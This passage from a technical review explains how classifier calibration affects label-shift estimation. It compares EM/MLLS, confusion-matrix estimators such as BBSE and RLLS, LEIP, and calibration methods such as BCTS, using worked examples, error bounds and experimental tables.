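EM was still far better than no correction in every row. Overconfidence had almost no effect on the estimates, even where it raised the ECE almost sixfold. Label bias barely changed the ECE but made the estimates worse. Ranking these two faults by top-label calibration error would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

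Sampling error may partly explain why overconfidence was so harmless. With 150 classes, even counting the true labels in each sample would have given a distance of 0.062, so sampling error would have masked most other effects. Overconfidence also makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample. In the worked example, suppose 40% of target inputs are positive and the sample contains 100 target inputs. The calibrated estimate has a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points. With $c = 0.95$, the estimate is 3.3 points too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 5.5 points, so its root-mean-square error is 6.4 points. The overconfident classifier has the smaller error because it pulls the estimate towards the source proportions, much as a prior does.

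This advantage disappears with more data or a larger shift. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error is 0.8 points for the calibrated classifier and 3.4 for the overconfident one. If 10% of those inputs are positive, the overconfident classifier's estimate is 13.3 points too high, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A confidence interval based on resampling the target data would be narrow and far from the true value.

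### Systematic bias and the choice of source proportions

On the same source, a miscalibrated classifier might output 0.9 with the signal and 0.3 without it. The true frequencies are still 0.8 and 0.2, so the classifier overstates the probability of the positive class in both cases. Its average output on the source is 0.6, although only half the inputs are positive.

Suppose there is no shift. If we set the source proportions by counting labels, EM starts with the proportion of positives at 0.5. All the shift weights are 1, so the first update returns the average output, 0.6. EM then adjusts for the rise from 0.5 to 0.6 as if it were a real shift, by raising every input's probability of being positive, which raises the next average too. The estimate converges to 81% positives, which gives the positive class a shift weight of 1.625 when the correct weight is 1.

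If we instead set the source proportions to the average output, EM starts at 0.6, the first update returns 0.6, and EM stops. The shift weights stay at 1, which is correct. Alexandari and colleagues prove in their Lemma A that, with no shift and enough data, EM converges to the source proportions it was given if and only if they equal the classifier's average predictions. Their proof follows the same steps as this example. Because the likelihood is concave, any fixed point of EM with all proportions positive is a global maximum.

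The correct target proportion is the shift weight multiplied by the labelled source proportion of 0.5, not the estimate of 0.6.

Lemma A covers only the case without a shift. The table shows results for the same classifier when the share of positives in the target data falls to 10%.

| Source proportions | Weight for positives, no shift | Weight for positives, target 10% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Counted from labels | 1.625 | 0.725 |
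| Average prediction | 1 | 0.36 |
| True weight | 1 | 0.2 |

Using the average prediction removes most of the error after the shift, but the weight is still nearly twice what it should be. Iqbal and colleagues also point out that matching the average prediction makes the outputs consistent with the source proportions overall but does not make each output a correct probability, which the likelihood requires. In their simulation with 150 classes and label bias, the estimate's distance from the true proportions was 0.077 with the average prediction and 0.083 with the true source proportions. With underconfident outputs, the distances were 0.093 and 0.118. In Alexandari and colleagues' experiments, estimating the source proportions by counting labels could make adaptation give worse results than no adaptation if calibration had left systematic bias.

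Iqbal and colleagues studied models that choose from a list of options without training on the task. These models have no training proportions, so the average prediction is the natural substitute for them. The total variation distance between the average prediction and the true class proportions was at most 0.033 for every model on a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, but between 0.17 and 0.38 on financial news sentiment. Large systematic bias therefore occurs in models from 2026, but it depends heavily on the task.

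Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, points out that if a classifier's outputs are the correct probabilities for a mix of classes other than the source's, dividing by the proportions of that mix gives the right likelihood. For example, suppose the classifier in the worked example was trained on data resampled to 60% positives. Its outputs would be 0.857 and 0.273, which are miscalibrated on the original source, but dividing by 0.6 and 0.4 still gives an estimate of exactly 10% positives in the shifted target. Dividing by the average prediction on the original source, 0.565, gives a shift weight of 0.29 for positives instead of 0.2. If we know that a classifier's bias comes from resampling, we should therefore divide by the resampled proportions.

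### Which kind of calibration is enough

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows. The consistency theorem of Garg and colleagues requires canonical calibration and a classifier that can tell the classes apart. In the proof, the second condition is linear independence, meaning that no class's distribution of outputs is a weighted combination of the others'.

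As before, the output vector $z = f(x)$ takes the place of the input. For any candidate weights $w$, the target distribution of outputs would be

$$p_w(z) = \sum_y p(z \mid y)\,p_s(y)\,w(y)$$

Label shift keeps $p(z \mid y)$ fixed, so the true weights reproduce the target distribution $p_t(z)$ exactly. Under canonical calibration, the MLLS objective equals the expected log-likelihood of the outputs under $p_w$, up to an additive constant. Maximizing it therefore minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p_t$ to $p_w$, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The true weights achieve zero, and linear independence ensures that no other weights do.

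Linear independence fails completely for the constant classifier, whose likelihood is flat. Partial failures are harder to notice. Suppose 50% of source images show cats, 30% dogs and 20% wolves, and a classifier recognizes cats but cannot tell dogs from wolves. It can still be canonically calibrated if it always splits the non-cat probability between dogs and wolves in the ratio 3:2. The ratio of output to source proportion is then the same for both classes, so the likelihood depends only on their combined share. EM would estimate that share correctly but still divide it 3:2, even if the target images included no dogs.

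Weaker forms of calibration do not guarantee consistency. With only top-label calibration, the estimate can be badly wrong even for two classes. Suppose half the source inputs show a signal, 90% of these are positive, and 30% of the others are positive, so 60% of the source is positive overall. A classifier outputs 0.8 with the signal and 0.2 without it. Its confidence is always 0.8, and it is right 90% of the time with the signal and 70% without it, which averages to 80%, so its ECE is zero. But if we take the source proportions from the labels, EM estimates 30% positives when the true figure is still 60%. Using the average prediction as the source proportion instead fixes this case, but if the true proportion then falls to 20%, the estimated weight for positives is 0.17 instead of 0.33.

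With only two classes, classwise calibration, which Garg and colleagues call marginal calibration, is the same as canonical calibration, so it rules out this example. For three classes, they construct a counterexample with six equally common inputs. True frequencies are in brackets.

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.7 (0.7) |
| 2 | 0.1 (0) | 0.7 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.2) |
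| 3 | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.7 (0.7) |
| 4 | 0.2 (0.3) | 0.7 (0.6) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 5 | 0.7 (0.8) | 0.1 (0) | 0.2 (0.2) |
| 6 | 0.7 (0.6) | 0.2 (0.3) | 0.1 (0.1) |

Each class makes up a third of the source. If the target proportions are 80%, 10% and 10%, the true shift weights are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but the likelihood is highest at about 2.41, 0.25 and 0.34. MLLS would therefore converge to proportions of 80.2%, 8.5% and 11.3%. (Garg and colleagues print weights of 2.51, 0.24 and 0.25, which are not quite the maximum, but their conclusion holds with either set.) The estimate for class 3 is wrong even though all its predicted probabilities are correct, because the likelihood depends on the whole probability vector, which contains errors for the other two classes.

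The counterexample proves that classwise calibration is not enough, but its errors are small, and an error of 1.5 percentage points would matter little in many applications. Classwise calibration also removes systematic bias, because it makes each class's average predicted probability equal its source proportion. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore correct when there is no shift, whichever way one sets the source proportions.

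### How much error can miscalibration cause?

Real classifiers are never perfectly calibrated, and target samples are finite. Garg and colleagues bound the combined effect. Let $w^*$ be the true shift weights, $\hat w$ the MLLS estimate and $m$ the number of target inputs. In simplified form,

$$\|\hat w - w^*\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{A}{\sqrt m} + C\,\mathcal E(f)\right)$$

The left side is the distance between the estimated and true weights. The term $A/\sqrt m$ bounds the sampling error, where $A$ is constant for a given confidence level. Quadrupling the number of target inputs halves this term.

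The term $C\,\mathcal E(f)$ limits the error from miscalibration and does not depend on $m$. Here $\mathcal E(f)$ is the square root of the canonical error measure introduced earlier, calculated on the source:

$$\mathcal E(f) = \sqrt{\mathbb E_s\,\|f(x) - p_s(\cdot \mid f(x))\|^2}$$

The proof shows that $C$ grows with the largest shift weight. When a class is rare in the source but common in the target, errors in its outputs matter more because they affect a larger share of the data.

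The last quantity, $\sigma$, is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak, and its smallest eigenvalue is the curvature in the flattest direction. On a sharp peak, a small disturbance to the likelihood barely moves the maximum. On a nearly flat one, the same disturbance can move it a long way. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore magnifies both kinds of error when the classifier separates some classes poorly. (The original bound uses two Hessians, one at the true weights and one at the weights MLLS would reach with unlimited target data, but a single eigenvalue can replace both.)

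With no shift, the Hessian is the average of $f(x)f(x)^\top$, the matrix of products of the outputs. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0.18 for the calibrated classifier in the worked example. If the signal appeared in 60% of positives and 40% of negatives, calibrated outputs would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the smallest eigenvalue would be 0.02. For a classifier that always outputs the source proportions, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the bound is infinite.

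Garg and colleagues tested this relationship on artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. They grouped the probabilities into bins and replaced each probability with its bin's average, which discards detail but keeps the classifier perfectly calibrated. With more bins, the smallest eigenvalue rose and the error in the estimated weights fell. Since calibration didn't change, the improvement came entirely from keeping more detail.

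More target data cannot remove the miscalibration term, but recalibrating on labelled source data can reduce it. Garg and colleagues show that doing so with $n$ held-out examples brings $\mathcal E(f)$ to within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the lowest value the recalibration method can reach. If the method can represent the exact correction, the whole error shrinks towards zero as $m$ and $n$ grow. Otherwise, some calibration error remains even with unlimited labels. For example, temperature scaling cannot correct the outputs 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2, because no single temperature lowers both.

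### What an upper bound leaves open

The actual error may be much smaller than Garg and colleagues' bound. With $c = 0.95$ and no shift, $\mathcal E(f)$ is 0.21, so the bound allows a substantial error, but the estimate's only error is sampling error.

A lower calibration error does not guarantee a better estimate either. In the earlier comparison of squared and square-rooted outputs, $\mathcal E(f)$ is 0.20 for the overconfident classifier and 0.19 for the underconfident one, yet the underconfident classifier's estimate is 16 points away from the true 30%, while the overconfident classifier's is 6 points away. The difference is due to curvature, as the smallest eigenvalue of the average output product on the source is 0.39 for the overconfident outputs and 0.056 for the underconfident ones.

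The bound's dependence on $\sigma$ is also pessimistic. Weakening the signal from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40% reduces the smallest eigenvalue by a factor of nine, so the sampling part of the bound grows ninefold, but the actual standard deviation of the estimate, with equal target classes, only triples.

Garg and colleagues' result also needs a regularity condition, that the weighted sum $\sum_y f_y(x)\,w(y)$ stays above some positive constant for every possible target input. The condition fails if the classifier puts almost all its probability on classes absent from the target, because the sum then approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit. Garg and colleagues argue that the condition is reasonable for a recalibrated classifier.

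### Later theory

Lecestre removes this condition for canonically calibrated classifiers. If the class distributions are also linearly independent, the error in the estimated proportions falls at the rate $m^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. A classifier that outputs the true class probabilities for every input has the same rate. Using a less informative classifier worsens only the constant, which matches the role of $\sigma$ in the earlier bound.

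For miscalibrated classifiers, Lecestre bounds the squared error in the proportions by a sampling term plus a term proportional to the average gap between the outputs and the ideal probabilities. The error itself could therefore grow with the square root of the gap. Halving a small gap would reduce that part of the bound on the error by only about 30%, whereas halving the calibration error halves the corresponding part of Garg and colleagues' bound. Lecestre also finds that classwise calibration removes one of the error terms but does not seem to be enough for consistency, which agrees with the three-class counterexample.

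These results describe how errors scale, but they are of little use for calculating a margin of error. Lecestre's proof has a constant of 2.1 million in front of the main sampling term. With two classes, a target sample would need more than 70 million inputs before the bound on the distance between the fitted and true distributions fell below the largest possible distance.

LEIP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces canonical calibration with a weaker requirement. After each correction, the class with the highest predicted probability must be the truly most probable one, but the probability itself can be wrong. Meeting this requirement does not guarantee a correct estimate, as LEIP's failure on the worked example showed.

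Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, replace the likelihood altogether, on the grounds that it may give inconsistent estimates when the model of $p_s(y \mid x)$ is wrong. Under label shift, any function $h$ of the input satisfies

$$\mathbb E_s[w(y)\,h(x)] = \mathbb E_t[h(x)]$$

The left side is an average over labelled source data, and the right side is an average over unlabelled target data. One can therefore solve for the weights without assuming that any output is a correct probability. Tian and colleagues choose $h$ to keep the variance low and prove that their estimator is consistent without calibration. Using the classifier's predicted probabilities as $h$ gives a form of BBSE, the best-known confusion-matrix estimator.

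## Confusion-matrix estimators and why they tolerate miscalibration

Confusion-matrix estimators count how often a classifier predicts each class in the target data, then correct the counts using error rates measured on labelled source data. They don't treat the classifier's outputs as probabilities, so miscalibration does not bias them. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, say this is why the estimators are widely used. But their estimates are less precise, because counting predicted classes discards much of the information in the outputs.

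### Correcting a count

In the running example, a signal appears in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and 26% of target inputs show it. A classifier that predicts "positive" whenever it sees the signal has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. If a fraction $q$ of the target is positive, the fraction of positive predictions is $0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$. Setting this equal to 0.26 gives

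$$\hat q = \frac{0.26 - 0.2}{0.8 - 0.2} = 10\%$$

which is correct. The probability $c$ that the classifier outputs with the signal does not appear in the formula. With $c = 0.95$, MLLS gives 23.3%, but the predicted classes are the same as with $c = 0.8$, so the corrected count is still 10%. Even $c = 0.3$ works. The classifier then predicts "positive" when the signal is absent, so its true-positive rate is 20%, its false-positive rate is 80%, and it predicts "positive" for 74% of the target. The formula again gives $(0.74-0.8)/(0.2-0.8) = 10\%$.

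Epidemiologists published a version of this correction in 1966 for a disease-screening test. *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) made estimating class proportions a machine-learning task of its own, called quantification. Quantification researchers call the correction "adjusted classify and count". Moreo recounts that machine-learning researchers later rediscovered it as black-box shift estimation (BBSE).

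### The general formula

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, introduced BBSE for any number of classes. As explained earlier, label shift leaves the distribution of outputs within each class unchanged, so the error rates $p(\hat y \mid y)$ stay the same, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. The frequency of each prediction in the target is therefore

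$$p_t(\hat y = i) = \sum_j p_s(\hat y = i,\, y = j)\, w_j$$

In matrix form this is $\mu = Cw$, where $\mu$ contains the target frequencies of the predictions and $C$ is the confusion matrix. BBSE estimates $C$ from labelled source data and $\mu$ from unlabelled target data, and solves for the shift weights:

$$\hat w = \hat C^{-1}\hat\mu$$

In the running example, 40% of source inputs are positives that the classifier labels correctly and 10% are positives that it misses, with the same figures for negatives:

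$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\ w_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.26\\ 0.74\end{pmatrix}$$

The solution is $w = (0.2, 1.8)$. Multiplying by the source proportions of 0.5 gives a target with 10% positives and 90% negatives.

This is the hard version, which uses only predicted classes. The soft version replaces each count with an average output. To compute entry $(i,j)$ of $C$, it takes $f_i(x)$ for source inputs of class $j$ and zero for all other source inputs, then averages over the whole source. $\mu_i$ becomes the average of $f_i(x)$ over the target. With $c = 0.95$, the average output for the positive class is 0.77 on source positives, 0.23 on source negatives and 0.284 on the target. The estimate is $(0.284-0.23)/(0.77-0.23) = 10\%$. An overconfident classifier distorts all three averages in the same way, so the distortion cancels.

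The soft version can work where the hard one fails. If a classifier outputs 0.9 with the signal and 0.6 without it, it predicts "positive" for every input, so the count of predicted positives contains no information about the class proportions. The classifier's average outputs are 0.84 on source positives, 0.66 on source negatives and 0.678 on the target, which still give an estimate of 10% positives in the target.

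### What BBSE needs instead of calibration

BBSE needs a classifier whose confusion matrix is invertible. The classifier described earlier, which cannot tell dogs from wolves, does not have one. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes. Their proportions can then no longer be estimated separately, but the estimates for the other classes can still be accurate.

Lipton and colleagues also state that the matrix is invertible if the classifier predicts each class more often for inputs of that class than for inputs of any other. The claim is true for two or three classes but can be false for four. In the table below, each column shows how the classifier labels inputs of one true class.

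| Prediction | True class 1 | True class 2 | True class 3 | True class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The largest entry in every row of the confusion matrix is on the diagonal, but a target split evenly between classes 1 and 2 produces each prediction 25% of the time, and so does a target split evenly between classes 3 and 4. No method could distinguish these targets using only the predictions.

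A better check is the smallest singular value of $C$, which is the shortest length a vector of length one can have after multiplication by $C$. It is zero if $C$ is not invertible, and 0.3 in the running example. Lipton and colleagues bound the error in the weights by a sampling error divided by this value. Poor separation between classes magnifies the error, as in the bound for MLLS, but this bound has no miscalibration term. For a perfect classifier, the smallest singular value equals the proportion of the rarest source class. The bound also grows with the size of the true shift weights, which is why they recommend training data with equal class proportions where possible.

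The estimated error rates must also be accurate. Suppose we measure them on 100 positive and 100 negative source inputs, which gives each rate a standard error of 4 percentage points. The estimate in the running example then has a standard deviation of about 6 points, even with unlimited target data. Nearly all of this variation comes from error in the measured false-positive rate, because 90% of the target is negative.

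Finally, the error rates must be the same in the source and target. If the signal appears in 25% of target negatives instead of 20%, then 30.5% of the target shows it, and BBSE estimates 17.5% positives instead of 10%. MLLS with calibrated outputs has the same error. The fit doesn't reveal the error, because BBSE has as many equations as unknowns and can fit almost any set of counts. Lipton and colleagues suggest testing the assumption by reweighting the source with the estimated weights and comparing other input features with those in the target.

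### Uncertainty in the estimated weights

Li and colleagues calculate a range of plausible weights instead of a single estimate. They put a confidence interval around each entry of $C$ and each entry of $\mu$, then keep all non-negative weights compatible with every interval. In the running example, if the intervals extend 0.03 either side of each entry of $C$ and 0.04 either side of each entry of $\mu$, the weight for positives can be anywhere from 0 to 0.53. The proportion of positives in the target could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 27%.

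Li and colleagues tested their method on nuImages, a dataset of driving photographs, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. The task was to output a set of classes that contains the true one at least 90% of the time. Sets built with the true shift weights fell short of 90%, which suggests that more than the class proportions differed between the cities. Sets built to allow for the range of plausible weights exceeded 90%, but Li and colleagues point out that the wide range compensated for part of the violation of label shift, and that this protection shrinks as the sample grows.

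### Regularising the estimate

When the confusion matrix is nearly singular, small errors in its entries can produce huge errors in its inverse. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, address this with a method called RLLS. They estimate the change in the weights, $\theta = w - 1$, which is zero for every class if there is no shift, and penalise large changes:

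$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \|\hat C\theta - \hat b\| + \Delta\,\|\theta\|$$

Here $\hat b$ is the difference between the frequencies of the predictions in the target and in the source, and $\Delta$ reflects the uncertainty in $\hat C$. In the running example, $\hat b = (-0.24, 0.24)$. If $\Delta$ is below 0.3, the smallest singular value of $\hat C$, the penalty has no effect and RLLS returns the BBSE answer of 10%. If $\Delta$ is above 0.3, RLLS returns $\theta = 0$, meaning no shift. The switch is abrupt because the norms are not squared and the example is symmetric. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues avoided squared norms because a squared penalty could shrink large shifts too much.

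A second step multiplies the estimated change by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, giving $\hat w = 1 + \lambda\hat\theta$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate in the running example is 30%, halfway between the unscaled estimate of 10% and the source proportion of 50%. This scaling adds bias, but it can help when the target sample is small. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues used the weights to retrain a classifier on MNIST with 1,000 source images. Ignoring the weights was best with very few target images, an intermediate $\lambda$ was best with 10 to 500, and the full weights were best with more than 1,000.

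On CIFAR-10, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues report that RLLS estimates the weights with up to ten times lower error than BBSE, with the largest gains for large shifts. They set $\Delta$ to a hundredth of its theoretical value because this gave better estimates, so the guarantee that motivates the method is much weaker for the version they tested. Garg and colleagues later found little difference between RLLS and BBSE on the same dataset.

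### The confusion matrix as a calibration step

Garg and colleagues show that BBSE involves calibration, although it doesn't require a calibrated classifier. Dividing a row of the hard confusion matrix by its total gives the true class frequencies among source inputs with that prediction. In the running example, the row for positive predictions, (0.4, 0.1), becomes (0.8, 0.2). If we replace each output with the frequencies for its predicted class, so that an overconfident 0.95 for the positive class becomes 0.8, the result is canonically calibrated, whatever the original outputs were.

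We can then run MLLS on these new probabilities. Garg and colleagues call this MLLS-CM. It gives exactly the same answer as hard BBSE whenever the BBSE weights are all non-negative, because those weights reproduce the frequencies of the predictions perfectly and no other weights can have a higher likelihood. The methods differ only when sampling error makes a BBSE weight negative. For example, if just 15% of the target sample shows the signal, BBSE estimates −8.3% positives, while MLLS-CM estimates zero. (Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before using them for training.)

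This calibration is coarse because all inputs with the same predicted class get the same probabilities. Suppose the signal has four strengths, equally common in the source, with true probabilities of being positive of 0.95, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05. A classifier that predicts "positive" for the two strongest is right 80% of the time, as before. The confusion matrix assigns 0.8 to both of these strengths, but a target with many inputs at 0.95 and few at 0.65 probably contains more positives than one with the reverse.

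The table compares three estimators on this example when 10% of the target is positive, assuming the confusion matrix is known exactly. The overconfident outputs are the true probabilities squared and rescaled to sum to one. The standard deviations are approximations for 100 target inputs and ignore clipping at zero.

| Estimator | Calibrated: long-run estimate | Calibrated: standard deviation | Overconfident: long-run estimate | Overconfident: standard deviation |
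|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard BBSE | 10% | 7.3 points | 10% | 7.3 points |
| Soft BBSE | 10% | 6.3 points | 10% | 6.4 points |
| MLLS | 10% | 5.3 points | 16.1% | 5.0 points |

With calibrated outputs, hard BBSE needs 1.9 times as many target inputs as MLLS for the same precision. Soft BBSE falls in between because it uses the four different outputs but reduces them to an average. With overconfident outputs, only MLLS is biased. At 100 inputs, its bias of 6.1 points is comparable to the sampling error of the other methods, but more data reduces the sampling error and not the bias.

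### Garg and colleagues' experiments

Garg and colleagues tested whether finer probabilities explain the advantage of MLLS. They compared it with BBSE, RLLS and MLLS-CM on artificial data from two overlapping bell curves, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The source classes were equally common. For the image datasets, they drew target class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution and sampled images to match. A smaller Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ produces more extreme proportions. They repeated each setting 100 times. MLLS used probabilities recalibrated with BCTS for the images and the true probabilities for the artificial data.

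MLLS had the lowest squared error in the weights in every comparison. Its error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the other methods, and its advantage was greatest for severe shifts. MLLS-CM performed about as well as BBSE throughout. Since MLLS-CM maximises the same likelihood as MLLS, the advantage of MLLS must come from its finer probabilities, as the algebra above also implies.

The binning experiment on artificial data, described earlier, provided a more direct test. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 0.195 with the confusion matrix and higher with four or more bins, so Garg and colleagues' bound correctly predicted which would do better. These bins used the true probabilities, but with real data we have to estimate the frequencies in each bin from a limited number of labels, so too many bins can make calibration worse.

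These experiments created label shift by resampling, which kept the error rates the same. They show that MLLS is more precise when the error rates stay the same and BCTS has corrected the probabilities. Without that correction, MLLS can do worse than BBSE, as Alexandari and colleagues had found.

### LEIP: counting corrected labels

Zhang and colleagues propose LEIP as a method that needs less calibration than MLLS but still uses the classifier's probabilities. It has four steps:

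1. Find the lowest recall of any class on held-out source data, where recall is the share of a class's inputs that the classifier labels correctly. If it is 85%, select the most confident 85% of target inputs.
2. Count the predicted classes of these inputs to get a first estimate of the target proportions.
3. Take the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence. Correct each one's probabilities using the current estimate, as in the E-step of EM, and add its most probable class to the count.
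4. Correct the probabilities of all target inputs using the final count, and count the most probable classes again.

The first step relies on accuracy under label shift being at least as high as the lowest recall. If that recall is 85%, at least 85% of target predictions are correct, apart from sampling error. But the *most confident* 85% can still include mistakes, unless every mistake has lower confidence than every correct prediction.

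Zhang and colleagues say that EM requires "complete calibration", meaning that the output equals the true class probabilities for every input. This is stronger than canonical calibration, which is enough for EM if the confusion matrix is invertible. EM gives the right answer with the confusion-matrix probabilities above, which are canonically calibrated but not completely calibrated.

LEIP only needs the top label to be right after each correction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing this for every target would take complete calibration, but argue that it usually holds without it. In the running example, LEIP gets stuck at 26%, and it can also move away from the right answer. If it reached the correct estimate of 10%, an input with the signal would have a 31% chance of being positive. The most probable class would then be negative for every input, so the final step would return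 0%.

Zhang and colleagues tested LEIP on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with 50 random targets per setting. They held out 2,500 source images for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for MNIST. They calculated the EM and LEIP weights by dividing the estimated target proportions by source proportions, which they took from either the average prediction or label counts. The table shows the average squared error in the weights, multiplied by 1,000, for severe shifts ($\alpha = 0.1$).

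| Dataset and calibration | RLLS | EM, average prediction | LEIP, average prediction | EM, counted labels | LEIP, counted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 | 8.43 | 7.21 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 | 2.47 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10, BCTS | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 3.17 | 2.07 |
| MNIST, none | 2.62 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, temperature scaling | 2.61 | 3.50 | 3.74 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
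| MNIST, BCTS | 2.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

RLLS's error barely changed with calibration, as expected of a confusion-matrix method. On CIFAR-10, when the source proportions came from the average prediction, BCTS cut LEIP's error by a factor of 6.1 and EM's by a factor of 4.4, so LEIP gained more from calibration in this test. LEIP beat EM in most rows, but not on MNIST with the average prediction and no BCTS.

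The choice of source proportions often mattered more than the choice between EM and LEIP. On uncalibrated MNIST, using label counts instead of the average prediction cut EM's error by a factor of ten, taking EM from slightly worse than RLLS to far better. With BCTS, the choice of source proportions made almost no difference, because BCTS removes most of the systematic bias that makes the average prediction differ from the label counts.

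Both datasets have only ten classes, and neural networks classify most of their images correctly with high confidence, which is the situation LEIP was designed for. The results may not carry over to harder problems.

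## Which calibration methods improve label-shift estimates

Temperature scaling is the usual way to calibrate a neural network, but it often does little for MLLS because it mainly corrects the confidence of the predicted class, while MLLS uses the whole probability vector. Alexandari and colleagues tested three alternatives that adjust each class separately, and found that the two with a constant for each class usually gave the best estimates. They tested only image classifiers, and results on text have been more mixed. In one large set of experiments, EM was on average less accurate than counting predictions when there were five or more classes.

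### Adjusting each class separately

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier $W_k$ and constant $b_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{W_k z_k + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{W_j z_j + b_j}}$$

No-bias vector scaling (NBVS) keeps the multipliers and sets every constant to zero. BCTS keeps the constants and replaces the multipliers with a single temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T + b_j}}$$

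Like temperature scaling, all three methods fit their parameters by minimising NLL on held-out source data. With 100 classes, temperature scaling has one parameter, NBVS has 100, BCTS has 101 and vector scaling has 200. With two classes, BCTS is the same as Platt scaling, a method from 1999 that passes the classifier's score through a logistic curve.

The constants remove systematic bias. If $n_k$ of the $n$ held-out inputs belong to class $k$, the derivative of the NLL with respect to $b_k$ is

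$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial b_k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_k(x_i) - \frac{n_k}{n}$$

When BCTS or vector scaling minimizes its loss on the held-out data, the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's frequency. Both methods therefore remove all systematic bias on the held-out data and, with enough data, nearly all of it on new source inputs. Temperature scaling and NBVS do not guarantee this. On CIFAR-10, Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling and NBVS left significantly more bias than BCTS or vector scaling.

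The earlier classifier outputs 0.9 with the signal and 0.3 without it, but the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2. The temperature with the lowest NLL is about 1.25, which gives 0.85 and 0.34. This brings the first output closer to its true frequency but moves the second further away. BCTS corrects both with a temperature of 1.10 and a constant of −0.61 for the positive class.

BCTS can also exactly correct a classifier trained on the wrong class proportions. Adding $b_k$ to a logit multiplies the probability of class $k$ by $e^{b_k}$ before the softmax rescales the total to one, just as a label-shift correction does. For the classifier trained on 60% positives, adding $\log(0.5/0.6)$ to the positive logit and $\log(0.5/0.4)$ to the negative logit turns its outputs of 0.857 and 0.273 back into 0.8 and 0.2.

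Multipliers are less direct because they leave a logit of zero unchanged but change a large logit a lot. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the original probabilities, but it does change the probabilities NBVS produces. None of the four methods can correct every error. For example, BCTS adds the same constant to the "dog" logit for every input, so it can't fix a classifier that overstates "dog" only when the main alternative is "wolf".

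### The image experiments

Alexandari and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of retinal photographs graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe diabetic retinopathy). For the first three, they held out 10,000 training images. In each trial, they drew $n$ of these for calibration and $n$ test images with new class proportions. They used the same held-out images to compute the confusion matrix for BBSE and RLLS, and the average prediction, which served as the source proportions for EM.

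The experiments used two kinds of shift. The first drew the target class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 1 or 10. The second, used for MNIST and CIFAR-10, set one class to 1% or 90% of the target data and divided the rest equally among the other classes. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments used ten networks trained from different random starting points, with ten trials on each, for a total of 100 trials per setting.

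The retinal dataset was smaller, with 3,514 labelled photographs. Each of 100 trials used 500, 1,000 or 1,500 of them for calibration and sampled targets from the rest. In the source data, 73% of eyes were healthy. In the targets, this was changed to 50% or 90%, while the relative proportions of the four disease grades stayed the same.

The table gives median results on CIFAR-10 for severe shifts ($\alpha = 0.1$) with $n = 8{,}000$. The last two columns show the average squared error in the shift weights. ECE and NLL are measured on test images with the source class proportions.

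| Calibration | ECE | NLL | MLLS error | Soft BBSE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70% | 0.299 | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.00% | 0.292 | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| NBVS | 0.93% | 0.276 | 0.00075 | 0.00098 |
| BCTS | 0.92% | 0.272 | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |
| Vector scaling | 0.97% | 0.272 | 0.00020 | 0.00103 |

Temperature scaling removed 63% of the expected calibration error (ECE) but only 13% of the error in the estimated weights. Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) had almost the same ECE, but its weight error was about 30 times lower. Without calibration, or with temperature scaling alone, maximum likelihood label shift (MLLS) was much worse than soft black-box shift estimation (BBSE). With BCTS, MLLS was more than four times better than uncalibrated soft BBSE.

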